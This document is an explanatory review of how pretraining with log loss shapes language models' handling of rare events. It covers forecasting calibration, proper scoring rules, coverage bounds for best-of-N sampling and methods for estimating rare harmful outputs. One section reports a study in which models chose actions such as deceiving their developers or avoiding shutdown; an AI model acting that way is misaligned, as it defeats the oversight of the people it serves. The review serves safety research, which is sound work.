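Forecasting tests can check stated probabilities against what happened, but mainly for events that aren't very rare. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) comes closest to testing what models learned in training. It tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or other help. On questions resolved after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" as the probability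 would have scored about 0.216, so the models did better than this baseline, but not by a lot. (These studies use the version of the Brier score that counts only the "yes" outcome, which is half the two-outcome score used earlier.) The models also tended to be wrong about the same events, which is a reason not to treat agreement among 241 models as 241 separate pieces of evidence.

A constant forecast with a Brier score of 0.216 also implies that the less common answer came up about 31% of the time, so rare events can't have made up much of the test.

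Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports results for low-probability forecasts separately. Five models answered 300 questions from another market, Kalshi, of which 40% resolved "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a probability below 10%. Its forecasts for them averaged 5.4%, but 7 of them (19.4%) happened. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of 7 or more happening would have been only about 0.3%. The model's low forecasts were too low, at least on this set.

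The other models' results are harder to interpret. The prompt called for a "yes" or "no", followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 got 65% of its yes-or-no answers right, yet only 34% of the events it rated above 90% happened, and it rated just one event below 50%. The most likely explanation is that it often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in "no". Nel treats these numbers as severe overconfidence, but some of the apparent overconfidence may come from a misunderstanding of the prompt.

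Two studies that gave models more information found better calibration. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gave 12 models summaries of recent news along with 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It found the models overconfident about likely events but "decently well-calibrated" below 10%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport, and compared the best-calibrated and worst-calibrated of 23 models. The two were similar in the middle of the probability range, but the best, o3, did much better below 10% and above 90%, where it was almost always right. However, the models in that test could see current market prices, so a good forecast at the low end may reflect only skill at choosing when to copy the market.

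None of these studies gives a separate result for events rarer than 1 in 100. Their lowest group runs from 0% to 10%, so it combines events that differ in probability by a factor of a thousand or more. Small samples make finer groups difficult. If a model forecasts $n$ independent events and none happens, the data show only that their average probability was below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. If all 300 of Nel's questions had concerned extremely rare events and none had happened, the data would show only that their average probability was below about 1%.

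Larger collections exist. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) gathered 11,355 resolved questions for *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* and kept 1,614 for testing. Yang and colleagues' events contained 72,136 yes-or-no propositions, an average of 53 per event. Many of those must have been long shots, such as a weak team winning a championship, so it might be possible to break down the low probabilities more finely. But this would mostly measure calibration on sport, where past seasons provide plenty of data, and many of the propositions depend on each other because only one team can win.

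Forecasting questions also have a selection effect, similar to reporting bias. People open a market when they think the answer is in doubt, so they don't ask whether a meteorite will hit a particular building this week. A model that does well on these questions has learned to forecast events that people considered worth asking about.

Good overall forecasting scores don't show that a model has learned how likely catastrophes are, either. In a tournament that Metaculus ran in spring 2026, the scores of a team of the best forecasting bots and a team of ten professionals did not differ significantly on 99 questions. Typical topics were Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. A forecaster could match the professionals on all 99 and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability of a pandemic.

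### Changing what the text says about AI

All of these studies tested finished models, so they can't show how far the amount of text on a subject caused the answers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text itself in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version used ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most documents about AI. The other two used the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

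They then described situations to the models, told them that they were AI assistants, and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

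| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

On the first set of questions, the fall from 45% to 9% may mainly reflect answers the models had picked up from thousands of similar stories. But the fall from 40% to 6% was on questions with no such stories, which suggests that the models learned something general about how an AI assistant behaves. Part of the effect survived fine-tuning. After both versions received the same fine-tuning and a prompt asking for good behaviour, the one trained on extra aligned text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version.

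The models' behaviour didn't simply follow the frequency of statements in their training text. Adding text about aligned AI lowered misalignment by 36 percentage points, while adding the same amount about misaligned AI raised it by only 6, with no increase on questions without matching documents. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra misaligned text behaved better than the ordinary one. The content of the documents may matter as much as their number. Tice and colleagues point out that their stories about aligned AI often show a system considering the harmful option and rejecting it, so a model trained on them learns both the temptation and how an aligned system responds. They trained only one model of each kind because each run was expensive, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

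Tice and colleagues tested how models behave and didn't ask them how likely an AI catastrophe is. More text about misaligned AI might raise a model's estimate of that risk without making the model misbehave, or make it misbehave without raising the estimate. The behaviours in the table are also far from rare. A model that picks the harmful option in 6% of two-way choices does so about once in 17 questions, and a test on this scale can't show whether the added text would change a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations.

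## Does log loss suit high-stakes decisions better than bounded scores?

A wrong probability does harm when it leads to a bad decision. Suppose a town can pay 1 unit for protection against a flood that would otherwise cost it 100,000. If the flood has probability $p$, going without protection costs $100{,}000p$ on average, so the town should pay whenever $p$ is above 1 in 100,000. In general, if protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, the threshold is $c=C/L$. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Angstrom.

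Suppose the flood's true probability is 1 in 10,000, and the town acts on whatever forecast it gets:

| Forecast | Decision | Expected cost | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | Protect | 1 | 0.00019998 | 0.0010 |
| 1 in a million | Don't protect | 10 | 0.00020000 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 100 | Protect | 1 | 0.00040 | 0.0105 |

The underestimate makes the town's expected cost ten times as high. It raises the expected log loss by 35%, but the expected Brier score by only 0.01%. If the flood comes, the correct forecast and the underestimate have nearly equal Brier scores, 1.9996 and 1.999996, while their log losses are 9.2 and 13.8.

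Log loss is clearly better than the Brier score at telling those two forecasts apart. But the forecast of 1 in 100 gets the worst score under both, even though it leads to the same decision as the correct forecast.

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are right, is a much cruder measure. It amounts to setting the decision threshold at one half, which treats a false alarm and a missed disaster as equally bad. Someone who never predicts the flood is 99.99% accurate. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and log loss was rare at all three.

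### Proper scores as averages over decisions

People often have different probability thresholds for protecting themselves against the same event, because protection costs some of them more than others. One way to score a forecast is to add up the losses it would cause at every threshold.

Count the disaster's cost as 1 and the cost of protection as $c$. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, a person who protects needlessly loses $c$. A person who fails to protect loses $1-c$, which is the cost of the disaster minus the cost of the protection that would have prevented it. A forecast of $q$ leads everyone with a threshold below $q$ to protect. If $w(c)$ is the weight on threshold $c$, the total loss is

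$$\int_q^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc\ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

Any such score is proper, because the true probability leads to the best decision at every threshold. It is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. Conversely, Shuford, Albert and Massengill showed in 1966 that smooth proper scores for yes-or-no events all have this form, and Schervish extended the result in 1989 to essentially every proper score. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain how to tell from a score's weights which thresholds it emphasizes.

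The weight for log loss is $1/\bigl(c(1-c)\bigr)$. With this weight, the first integrand becomes $1/c$ and the second becomes $1/(1-c)$, so the integrals equal $-\ln q$ and $-\ln(1-q)$. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. A constant weight of 4 gives its two-outcome version, $2(1-q)^2$ and $2q^2$.

Forecasts of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million lead to different decisions only for people whose thresholds for acting lie between those two numbers. The Brier score puts about 0.01% of its weight on that range. Log loss, as Flores and colleagues point out, weights thresholds evenly on the log-odds scale, so every factor of ten among small probabilities gets about the same weight. It therefore puts about as much weight on that range as on all the thresholds from 10% to 92%.

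Log loss gives roughly equal weight to each factor of ten between a threshold and zero. There are infinitely many of these, so its total weight near zero is infinite and its penalty is unbounded. A forecast of zero for an event that then happens is wrong for everyone, however low their threshold. A bounded score has only finite total weight, so it must give almost no weight to thresholds below some point. The best argument for log loss in high-stakes settings is that thresholds are near zero when a small precaution could prevent an enormous loss.

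The argument also applies to a language model choosing among thousands of tokens. Log loss on a token equals the log loss on any yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it is a number, plus the log loss on identifying the token once the answer is known.

### What the weights leave out

Log loss has no term for harm, and its weights on decision thresholds don't make up for this because they are the same for every event. It rewards precision about a harmless coincidence as though someone might need to act on it at a threshold of 1 in 100,000, even though nobody will ever need to.

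The size of the stakes doesn't affect the weights either, because a threshold is a ratio. The threshold is the same for paying \$1 to avoid losing \$100,000 as for paying \$1 million to avoid losing \$100 billion. Log loss therefore suits high-stakes decisions only in that it is sensitive to low probabilities. In pretraining, those are probabilities of text rather than the flood probability the town needs.

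### When nobody knows the threshold

Developers of a general-purpose model can't know which decisions people will base on its forecasts. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, give a reason to choose log loss in that situation. They prove that, for a yes-or-no event with true probability $p$ and forecast $q$,

$$\text{expected extra loss under another score}\;\le\;K\times\text{expected extra log loss}$$

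where $K$ can be any number greater than half the other score's weight at a threshold of one half. It doesn't depend on $p$ or $q$. For the two-outcome Brier score, $K$ is just above 2, so a forecast within 0.001 nats of the best possible log loss is within about 0.002 of the best possible Brier score.

A forecast of zero for a rare event adds almost nothing to the expected Brier score but makes the expected log loss infinite, so a good Brier score does not guarantee a good log loss.

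The theorem covers strictly proper scores that meet four other conditions:

- A forecast that was certain and correct has no loss.
- Mistakes about outcomes that can't happen add nothing to the expected loss.
- The loss is a smooth function of the forecast, with three continuous derivatives.
- The loss is convex in the forecast for each outcome, meaning that its graph never bends downwards.

Convexity is more restrictive than it looks. In a shorter paper, *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018), Painsky and Wornell show that for thresholds below one half it implies

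$$w(c)\le\frac{w(1/2)}{2c}$$

Log loss's weights grow in proportion to $1/c$ as the threshold $c$ approaches zero, which is the fastest growth the theorem allows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover scores that emphasise very low thresholds even more heavily. It also excludes scores whose weight peaks sharply at one low threshold, such as the town's. For events with more than two outcomes, Painsky and Wornell prove a similar bound for a narrower class of scores that includes the Brier score.

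They identify slower convergence as the drawback of this generality. As a forecast approaches the truth, its extra log loss can't shrink at a faster rate than its extra loss under the other scores.

Painsky and Wornell also examined 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. Several times, the national weather service had forecast a zero chance of rain and it then rained, so its log loss was infinite. They adjusted the forecasts with a formula whose two parameters minimised log loss on data from January. The average log loss fell to 0.234, while the squared error barely changed, from 0.0676 to 0.0675. The error rate at a threshold of 35%, which the weather service used, rose slightly from 8.98% to 9.01%.

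Avoiding zero probabilities barely worsened the forecasts' scores on the other measures. But the experiment isn't evidence that training with log loss produces better forecasts of rare events, because rain fell in 9% of cases, which isn't rare, and the experiment only adjusted existing forecasts.

### Tailoring a score to a decision

Anyone who knows the threshold can choose a score that concentrates on it. Buja and colleagues developed the beta family for this purpose, with weights

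$$w(c)=c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta=0$ gives log loss, and $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives the Brier score apart from a constant. When both parameters are positive, the average threshold under these weights is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Raising both in the same proportion concentrates the weight around that average.

The town could use $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=99{,}999$, which gives an average threshold of 1 in 100,000. If it scales the score so that a forecast of zero has a loss of 100,000 when the flood comes, a forecast of $q$ has a loss of $100{,}000(1-q)^{100{,}000}$ when the flood comes. The three forecasts in the table then have expected losses of 1.00, 9.05 and 1.00, close to the actual costs of 1, 10 and 1. Log loss doesn't come close to matching those costs. This score is also bounded, so a score can suit a high-stakes decision without an unbounded penalty, provided its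 weight is on the right thresholds.

But such a score is nearly useless for any other decision. It gives almost the same loss to forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, so it wouldn't help a neighbouring town with a threshold of 10%. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, call scores like this "practically non-strict", because many forecasts have almost the same expected loss as the true probability, even though the true probability still has the lowest.

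Flores and colleagues suggest a compromise, averaging over a plausible range of thresholds, in response to medical statisticians' complaint that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would consider. Restricting log loss to thresholds between 1 in a million and 1 in 10, for example, caps the penalty at 11.5 nats and keeps the even weighting within that range. The restricted score can't distinguish a forecast of zero from one of 1 in a million, but nobody with a threshold in the range would act differently on the two forecasts.

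Tailoring the score to the decision threshold should help most when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. Buja and colleagues warn that log loss can make such a model do badly at both very low and very high thresholds because it weights both heavily. Using medical records from 724 people, they fitted a simple model of diabetes risk with log loss and again with a score that emphasised high probabilities. The tailored version made less serious errors overall at a threshold of 95%. Its advantage was borderline at 90%, and it did slightly worse at 50%. Buja and colleagues expect smaller gains for more flexible models, which presumably include large neural networks.

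Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, found a similar pattern in simulations. He fitted the same simple model to data it could represent exactly and to data it couldn't, then measured the average decision loss for the worst of three groups of users. Log loss had the best average result when the model could represent the data exactly and the worst when it couldn't, about 4% behind the Brier score. None of the three groups had mostly extreme thresholds, so the simulations don't establish how log loss would perform in decisions about catastrophes.

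### How much the choice of score matters

Merkle and Steyvers found that the choice of score can change who looks like a good forecaster. Among ten people who answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events, the rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss was only 0.15. The person ranked third by the Brier score was last by log loss because some of their most confident forecasts were wrong. Bickel found much higher correlations in data from over a thousand students, so Merkle and Steyvers's small sample may explain part of the difference.

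The average forecast beat 519 of 624 individual forecasters under the Brier score, but only 333 under a beta score with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=3.45$, which emphasises low-probability forecasts. It did well when nothing changed, but it gave some changes too low a probability, a mistake the beta score penalises heavily.

Merkle and Steyvers recommend setting $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ first, to match the decision-maker's costs, and then trying several values of $\alpha+\beta$. In their data, the value of $\alpha+\beta$ made little difference when the threshold was between 20% and 80%. It mattered more at extreme thresholds, so choosing it is especially difficult for anyone evaluating forecasts of catastrophes.

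### Grading estimates of very rare outputs

The score that Parulekar and Liu built for estimates of very rare outputs makes this choice explicit. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. If an output's true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the loss is

$$\int_p^q (c-p)\,(c+\varepsilon)^{-s}\,dc$$

This is the expected extra loss from a score with weight $(c+\varepsilon)^{-s}$. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the total weight near zero finite, so an estimate of exactly zero gets a large but finite loss. The exponent $s$ controls the balance between overestimates and underestimates. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, hundredfold errors compare as follows:

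| $s$ | Equivalent score for small probabilities | Loss from overestimate ÷ loss from underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 10,000 |
| 1 | Log loss | 26 |
| 1.5 | None in common use | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 1/26 |
| 3 | None in common use | 1/10,000 |

Earlier researchers used the Itakura–Saito loss for this task. The ratio of 26 for log loss is the one found earlier for forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

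For catastrophic-risk audits, Parulekar and Liu suggest an $s$ of 3 to 6, which would produce many false alarms in order to avoid underestimates. By that standard, log loss penalizes underestimates far too little, although it penalizes them much more than the Brier score does. Painsky and Wornell's guarantee does not apply here because, with $\varepsilon$ negligible, these weights grow faster near zero than the guarantee's conditions allow.

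Evaluators can also give rarer outputs more weight in the average, for example ten times the weight for an output that is ten times rarer. The score stays proper because the weight depends on the true probability, which the estimate can't affect. Developers couldn't do this in pretraining because nobody knows the true probabilities there.

Parulekar and Liu tested four estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers. Their own method searches the model's internal activations in stages that move closer to the rare output. At $s=1.5$, it had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with an older method on the two-layer model. At $s=2$, the older method won because it tends to overestimate. The estimates were the same in both comparisons, so an evaluator who chooses $s$ after seeing the results can determine which method wins.

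The tests used random sequences of tokens as inputs, so they don't show which method would do best on real prompts. The reference probabilities were also uncertain because they came from about 4.3 billion samples. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in those samples, so its estimated probability would have a standard error of 48%. Giving extra weight to the rarest outputs therefore emphasizes the least reliable reference values.

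## What does the spread of probability from pretraining make possible later?

A model that answers a question correctly only 1 time in 1,000 can still be useful if developers can recognise the correct answer. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score. If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

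If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, a thousand draws will produce at least one success 63% of the time. If $p$ is 1 in a billion, they will do so about one time in a million, and if $p$ is zero, no number of draws will produce a success.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In the version that developers use for maths and programming, the model generates responses, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of those that pass. If none pass, training has nothing to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding models only when they produced a particular quotation. Models that hadn't produced it in 10,000 samples before training never learned to.

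Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also teach abilities the base model lacked, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models do better after reinforcement learning when $k$ is small, but according to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), base models often catch up when $k$ is large. This suggests that the base models already gave the successful responses some probability.

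Reinforcement learning can also reduce the spread it depends on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes models that became more reliable on a single attempt but solved fewer distinct problems than the base model over many attempts. Best-of-N avoids this because it always samples from the base model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) emphasises this difference from reinforcement learning, which samples from a model that keeps changing.

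### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how badly a model underestimates the responses it would need. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the model's. The coverage profile is the chance that a response drawn from the true distribution is one whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of at least $N$:

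$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Despite the name, a lower value is better. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 2%, 2% of responses in the data are ones the model produces at most a hundredth as often as it should.

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over the same responses, while the coverage profile is the probability that $\ln(P/Q)$ is at least $\ln N$. If the model gives zero probability to a response that can occur, the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile rises only by that response's true probability.

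Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile limits how far best-of-N can fall short. In the example with $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ at 2%, 921 draws are enough to bring the success rate within 3 percentage points of that of a single draw from the true distribution. Conversely, for any model and any $N$, best-of-N falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$ on some task. The task in their proof rewards only responses to which the model assigns far too little probability.

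A low KL divergence also guarantees good coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by $(\ln N - 1)$. But the KL divergence of a whole response usually grows with its length. If a model's avoidable loss is 0.05 nats per token, the KL divergence for a 1,000-token response is 50 nats, and the bound is uninformative until $N$ exceeds $10^{22}$.

Neither quantity can be measured directly on real text, because nobody knows $P$. *TailSFT* (2026) therefore uses pass@k with a large $k$ as a practical substitute for the coverage profile.

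### The coin example

Suppose a coin lands heads with a small probability $p$, and a forecaster uses the maximum likelihood estimate of $p$, which is the share of heads in $n$ tosses. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $n$ is 1,000, there is a 90% chance that heads never appears. Her estimate is then zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. More tosses make this less likely but never impossible, so the expected KL divergence is infinite for any $n$.

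Chen and colleagues consider two cases, and the coverage profile is at most of order $1/n$ in both. When $n$ is much larger than $1/p$, heads almost certainly appears often enough for the estimate to be at least half of $p$, so the forecaster doesn't underestimate the probability of either outcome by more than a factor of two. When $n$ is smaller than that, she may never see heads, but then $p$, and therefore the uncovered probability, can't be much more than $1/n$.

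The expected missing mass from heads, $p(1-p)^n$, has a similar limit. For any $p$, it is at most about $0.37/n$, or 0.037% for 1,000 tosses.

### Coverage under maximum likelihood

Chen and colleagues' main theorem extends the result from coins to language models. It considers a set of candidate models, from which training picks the one that makes $n$ training examples most probable. Let $M(\alpha)$ be the number of representative models needed for every candidate to have one whose log probabilities are within $\alpha$ of its own on every response. A richer set needs more representatives. For $N\ge8$, the chosen model satisfies the following bound with probability at least $1-\delta$:

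$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\ln N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left(\frac{\ln M(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right)+\frac{\ln M(c\ln N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $c$ is a fixed constant, and the symbol $\lesssim$ omits another constant factor. The first term falls as $N$ rises, so the bound is tighter for severe underestimates than for mild ones. The second term corresponds to the coin's $1/n$. It depends only on coarse differences between models, because $c\ln N$ is a wide tolerance. Neither term explicitly includes the length of the response or the largest value of $P/Q$, both of which can inflate the KL divergence.

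The proof relies on how steeply log loss penalizes underestimates. If a model underestimates the probability of a training response by a factor of at least $N$, its loss on that response is at least $\ln N$ higher than the true distribution's. For example, a model that underestimates the responses in 1% of a million training examples by a factor of 1,000 loses an extra 6.9 nats on each of those 10,000 examples, or 69,000 nats in total. Spreading the freed probability over the other responses gains only about 0.01 nats on each of the remaining 990,000 examples, or roughly 10,000 nats. The model ends up about 59,000 nats behind the true distribution, so it can't be the maximum likelihood choice if the true distribution is among the candidates.

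A model might also gain by fitting accidents of the sample. Chen and colleagues limit these gains with a version of a standard argument. The average of $Q/P$ over the true distribution is at most 1, so any one model has at most an $e^{-t}$ chance of beating the true distribution by $t$ nats on the sample. A richer set contains more models that might do so by chance, which is why $M$ appears in the bound. Dividing the possible gain by the penalty of $\ln N$ per miss gives the first term, which therefore depends on the growing penalty rather than on locality.

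The theorem assumes that one of the candidates matches the true distribution exactly and that training finds the maximum likelihood model. It also assumes that the data are independent pairs of prompts and responses, which pretraining documents are not. Applying the result to a later task also requires that the prompts come from the same distribution as in pretraining and that good responses are reasonably common in the data. For example, if only 10% of the responses in the data are correct, the error on the task can be ten times the uncovered probability.

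For many simple sets of models with $d$ adjustable parameters, the bound is roughly $d/n$, ignoring logarithms. For a language model with more parameters than training documents, this would exceed 1 and so be useless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of richness is conservative. For a simplified kind of language model, they prove another bound that doesn't grow with the number of parameters. It depends instead on how many tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text. The theorem shows how log loss can preserve useful responses, but it doesn't give a numerical guarantee for any current model.

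### A test on graphs

Chen and colleagues also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph in the main experiment had four valid paths, and the training data used a rule to select one. The rule for 90% of the graphs was the reverse of the rule for the other 10%, and working out which rule applied was too difficult for the model. As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, but the coverage profile improved and then got worse as the model concentrated on the more common rule. The two measures predicted best-of-$N$ success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

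A simplified version of the task makes the reason clearer. Suppose a model knows which path each rule would select but not which rule applies:

| Probability on the common and rare rules' paths | Average log loss | Success with 2 draws | Success with 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.325 | 91% | 96.5% |
| 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 75% | 99.9% |

The even split has a much worse log loss, but ten draws from it almost always include the right path. Any strictly proper score would still be best on average with 90% and 10%, since those are the true probabilities given the information available to the model. Someone planning to draw ten responses would want a more even split than the true probabilities.

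The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model couldn't learn the true distribution. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the number of intermediate steps in the path from 8 to 24. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile didn't. About 6% of the graphs were too hard to learn, and they raised the KL divergence more on longer paths. Both experiments used small models on artificial tasks, so they are better evidence that KL divergence and coverage can behave differently than of how often they do in large-scale pretraining.

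### Events rarer than one in n

The theorem allows a model to miss any particular event that is rarer than about $1/n$. With a billion independent training examples, a model could give zero probability to a type of response whose true probability is 1 in 10 billion. This would add only $10^{-10}$ to the coverage profile, well within the bound. Neither best-of-N nor reinforcement learning could then recover responses of that type.

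A better proof could not remove this gap in general. Chen and colleagues construct sets of models for which maximum likelihood has at least a 50% chance of leaving a constant multiple of $d/n$ uncovered, even when $N$ is very large.

Like log loss, the coverage profile doesn't account for harm. Failing to cover the only accurate description of how a particular disaster begins counts the same as failing to cover an equally rare joke. A network may still learn about such a disaster from related text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

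### Probability on harmful outputs

Repeated sampling can also produce responses that developers don't want. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) report in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, even very rare harmful outputs become likely.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable token. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

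Another language model judged the answers. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Olmo's figure was lower, so errors on its answers must have been rarer than that, but they could still account for some of the increase. The experiment also can't separate the effect of log loss in pretraining from the effects of the softmax and of fine-tuning.

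### Estimating probabilities that sampling can't reach

If an output has probability $p$, an estimate of $p$ from $n$ direct samples has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10% would therefore take about 100 billion samples.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the rare output is more common. It then weights each sample to correct for the change:

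$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{Q(y_i)}{R(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $Q$ is the model's distribution, $R$ is the proposal, and $h$ is 1 for the outputs of interest and 0 for all others. If the rare output has a probability of one in a million under the model and one half under the proposal, each occurrence gets a weight of about two in a million. About half the samples are the rare output and the rest contribute zero, so the average is about one in a million. But the proposal has to cover every form of the rare output. If it almost never produces one form that the model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

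Angell and colleagues used a modified version of each model as the proposal distribution. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful output.

Some of the estimates were far below one in a million, too low to check against 10,000 direct samples. The probabilities also varied widely between wordings of the same request. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of 25 alternatives. Developers may therefore learn little about the model's behaviour in use from an accurate estimate for one wording.

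Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a setting much like that of Parulekar and Liu's later tests. They tested methods for estimating how often small models, given random inputs, would output a target token, with some targets as rare as 1 in a billion. The models always output their most probable token. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would produce a one-in-a-billion token 0.00007 times on average.

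Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried to extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The better of their two extrapolation methods splits each run's activations into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns the 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations. This method was more accurate than a constant guess.

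Extrapolation is still worth working on because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that produce the rare output. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that catastrophic inputs may be too rare to find. It gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is $10^{-40}$. But assuming independence is risky here, because if a single cause activated all 20 features and occurred once in a million inputs, the true probability would be at least one in a million.

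The Center acknowledges that its methods hadn't beaten importance sampling. It also describes a problem with fitting a model of the activations by minimising KL divergence. A feature that represents lethality could be essential for estimating the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical activations, so a loss that averages over typical inputs does little to make the model learn it. The Center wants a loss that is more sensitive to such features, but hasn't found one.

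Dorman and colleagues estimated how often their story model writes hard-to-read text by sampling from distributions tilted towards such text. Using about 400 million tokens, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach with the same number of tokens. The least readable outputs were often highly repetitive, and one repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such text a high probability even though no person would write it. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the sampling runs, some estimates for the rarest outputs changed substantially, so those estimates are probably reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

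### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues' method draws every token from the original model and needs no proposal distribution. It generates many responses in parallel and periodically groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses from groups with few members and discards some from groups with many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

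For example, if 1 of 100 unfinished responses looks promising, it starts with a weight of 0.01. The method could replace it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002, and keep 50 of the other 99 responses with a weight of 0.0198 each. If 10 of the 50 copies end in the rare event, and none of the other responses do, the estimate is 0.002.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the responses, but bad groups make it much noisier. Liu and colleagues tested a model that writes children's stories, using a prompt for which a toxic continuation had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The version whose estimates varied least grouped the responses by the model's activations at first and by a toxicity score later. It was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, compared with 0.38 times for using the toxicity score throughout and 0.18 times for random groups.

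Even the best version was unreliable in a single run. With 14,336 samples per run, its estimates averaged $1.29\times10^{-5}$ over 40 runs, with a standard deviation of $2.00\times10^{-5}$. The reference value of $1.24\times10^{-5}$ is also uncertain, since it corresponds to only 13 toxic stories among about a million direct samples.

Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method on the same prompt and got a standard deviation of $3.72\times10^{-5}$, which is worse than the roughly $2.9\times10^{-5}$ that direct sampling would give with the same budget. The 10- to 20-fold saving evidently depends on how well the proposal suits the task.

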